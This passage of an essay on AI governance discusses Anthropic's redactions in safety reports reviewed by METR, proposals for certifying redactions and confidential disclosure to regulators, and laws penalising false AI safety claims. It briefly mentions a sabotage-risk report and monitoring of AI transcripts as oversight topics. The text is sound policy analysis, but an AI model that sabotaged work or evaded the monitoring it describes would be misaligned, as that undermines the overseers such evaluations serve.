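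Anthropic's reasons for secrecy are better than most companies'. In October it argued that some information about its safety work could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It described the redactions in this study as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a serious argument for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly. But withholding those details also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular redaction served.

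In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wished for fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full evidence. A subpoena would suit the problem well, because legislators could read the redacted parts without revealing them to rivals. But it depends on political will. A routine arrangement would be better, in which a second evaluator reads the complete version and certifies that the redacted evidence supports the public conclusions.

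In its March 2026 review of a sabotage report, METR read the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. A similar assessment would be useful for every redacted report. Most commercial secrets lose their value with time, so a contract could make redactions expire after eighteen months unless the developer gave a new reason. Outsiders could then check whether the evaluator's judgement of the redactions had been sound.

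Even a carefully worded finding tends to lose its qualifications as it spreads. AP (2026) reported in its opening sentence that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning there that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks. Advertisers who skipped the details of an ABC report made similar mistakes. An evaluator should put the range and the main limit in the headline finding, for example "probably about twice as fast, possibly 1.3 to 3 times, on tasks with clear answers".

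### Legal penalties for false safety claims

Several laws now punish false statements about AI, though they cover different audiences and their penalties vary enormously.

| Law | False statements it covers | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Public statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
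| New York's RAISE Act | Similar statements | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| The EU's AI Act | Incorrect or misleading information given to the European Commission on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission has had power to fine since August 2026 |
| The US Federal Trade Commission Act | Claims likely to mislead consumers | Usually an order to stop, with fines for breaking it | In force |

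California's SB 53 is the closest AI equivalent to a law against false circulation figures. It forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead the public about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general enforces the law in court. When a developer redacts a document the law requires, it must describe the redaction and give the reason as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years, which solves the problem the ABC had with Newsday's missing records.

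The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Some exemption is necessary, because a developer can be honestly wrong about a risk and would otherwise publish as little as possible. But it makes vague claims very hard to punish. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" would almost certainly be exempt, since the company's own central estimate supported it. A claim that a monitor read every transcript, when it had read 60% of them, would be much easier to prosecute. Because false claims are easier to punish when they are precise, developers have a legal reason to stay vague unless an evaluator or regulator insists on detail.

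California's $1 million penalty is also tiny for the companies it covers. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earns that much in about ten minutes. Under the European rule, the same developer could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The AI Act's offence covers only what a company tells the Commission, not what it tells the public, but the Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an independent audit. They share this weakness with the Newspaper Publicity Act of 1912, which made publishers swear to their circulation figures but did not provide for anyone to check them.

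American consumer protection law is older and has already been used against a false capability claim. Workado, a small company, advertised that its tool could recognise AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2025 that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than chance. The commission did not have to prove that Workado meant to deceive anyone. But the settlement only required the company to stop making such claims without good evidence and to notify its customers. The law is also meant to protect consumers, so it is better suited to a misleading test score in an advertisement than to a false assurance given to people who never use the product.

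For a developer that sells shares, false claims may be most expensive under securities law. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue a company over a material false statement in its registration document without proving intent. Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold appears in such a document, so the company had a strong reason to word it carefully. A 1% fall in the share price of a company worth $2 trillion would cost shareholders $20 billion, although only some of them could claim. But investors would sue only after the price had fallen, and a false claim about a danger to outsiders might not affect the price until somebody had been hurt.

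Officials can use these laws only if they learn that a statement is false. An evaluator may know this from evidence that the developer has redacted, but a contract that forbids disclosure would prevent the evaluator from telling them. The contract should let the evaluator give the full evidence in confidence to the California attorney general, the European Commission or any other authority with power over the claim. The developer would keep its secrets from competitors, but before publishing a safety claim it would have to consider that an outsider with the evidence could report a false one.
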